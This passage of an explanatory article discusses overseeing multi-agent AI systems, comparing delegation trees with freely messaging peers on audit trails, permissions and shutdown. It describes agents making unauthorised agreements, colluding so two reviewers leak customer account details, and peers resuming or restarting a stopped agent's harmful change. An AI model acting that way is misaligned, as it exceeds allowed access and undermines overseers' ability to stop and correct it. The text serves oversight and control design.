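Delegation leaves a chain of assignments. A user gives the parent agent a job, the parent gives part of it to a subagent, and the parent accepts the result. At each link, an overseer can ask whether the instruction was reasonable and whether anyone checked the work. The chain is much less useful when one link is unreadable. If a Codex subagent deletes a database and the parent's instructions can't be read, the developer may be unable to show whether the parent told it to.

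With free messaging, agents can together reach a decision that none of them had the authority to make, as when Anthropic's agents agreed to truces without their users' approval. Reid and colleagues warn that people have fewer opportunities for direct oversight when they leave decisions to networks of agents, and that gaps in governance can open up between the agents.

Developers can reduce this problem without forbidding messages. They can give every task one owner, record which agent made each change, and require a named person to approve anything hard to undo, such as releasing the new login service.

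### Limiting permissions

Permissions limit damage even when nobody is reading the messages. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex restricts the files and network connections that an agent's commands can use. OpenAI also lets administrators set requirements that users can't override. For example, a rule can allow an agent to look at proposed code changes on GitHub.

Delegation makes it easier to keep permissions narrow because the parent sets the task before the subagent starts. The speed reviewer needs to read the code and use a test server, and it loses that access when it returns its result. An agent that keeps running and takes on many kinds of work tends to need permissions for all of them.

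Permissions can also combine in ways that are hard to see by looking at any one agent. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Suppose the security reviewer can read customers' accounts but has no internet access, while the test reviewer has internet access but can't read the accounts. Neither could leak account details alone. But if they can message each other, the security reviewer might include account details in a bug report, and the test reviewer might paste that report into a public forum to ask for help.

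Under delegation, the details would have to pass through the parent, and a program could check the return for them. This protection is easily lost, for example if the parent copies the whole return into its next brief or if both reviewers can use the same folder. An overseer therefore has to consider what a connected group of agents can do together under either scheme.

All agents in OpenAI's interface share the same tools. However, the developer's program runs any tools the developer has defined, and each request includes the name of the agent that made it. The program could therefore accept a file edit from `/root` and refuse the same edit from `/root/speed`. It can't do this for built-in tools, which OpenAI runs itself.

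### Stopping a tree and stopping peers

To stop a run, an overseer needs a way to reach all of its agents. Codex users had no single place to do this until August 2026. They could list the subagents in a session but do little more than select one, and only the orchestrator could use the tool that gave a fuller list of agents. *The Codex Agents Dashboard* (2026) describes a panel, added in version 0.149, that lets a person directly control several agents' tasks at once.

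In a tree of agents, stopping a parent can stop every agent below it, as in structured concurrency. The program has to enforce this, or the subagents keep running after their parent stops. Subagents left running usually do limited damage, because an ordinary subagent has one bounded task and, unlike a fork, isn't given the rest of the plan.

Peers that hold copies of each other's plans are harder to stop one at a time. Suppose an overseer stops the agent that proposed a harmful change. The others still have its messages in their contexts and can make the change themselves. If they share a task list, one of them may see that the stopped agent's task is unfinished and claim it. They may also restart the stopped agent, for example with a follow-up task in OpenAI's interface.

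Stopping many agents separately is also unreliable. If a stop command has an independent 99% chance of working on each agent, it stops every agent in a group of 20 about 82% of the time, and in a group of 80 about 45% of the time. The same odds apply to a tree of subagents if the overseer has to stop each one separately. But every subagent in a tree has a known parent, so the program can easily keep a complete list of them. A program can also keep a list when agents message freely, as Claude Code does for each team.

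The most dependable way to stop the agents is to shut off something they all need and none of them controls, such as the program that runs them or the account they use to call the model. This works for a tree or a mesh, as long as one person or company controls that program or account. It doesn't work for peers that run on different companies' systems, because several overseers would have to act together.

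The order of steps in a shutdown also matters. An overseer can first block new agents and new messages so that the group can't restart itself, then withdraw permissions so that any agent the stop command misses can do little harm. After that, the overseer can end the running turns and look for leftover background processes. The overseer also needs to check for saved plans, because an agent that later opens one could resume the stopped agent's work.

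Stopping suddenly has its own risks. For example, it could leave the test server without a security check that the speed reviewer had turned off and was about to turn back on. In a tree, the overseer can look up which task involved that server, while in a mesh the reviewers may have arranged the change between themselves. A record of every change, with a way to reverse it, would help in both cases. No published test seems to halt the same job under both schemes, so this comparison is based on how the programs work, not on measured results.
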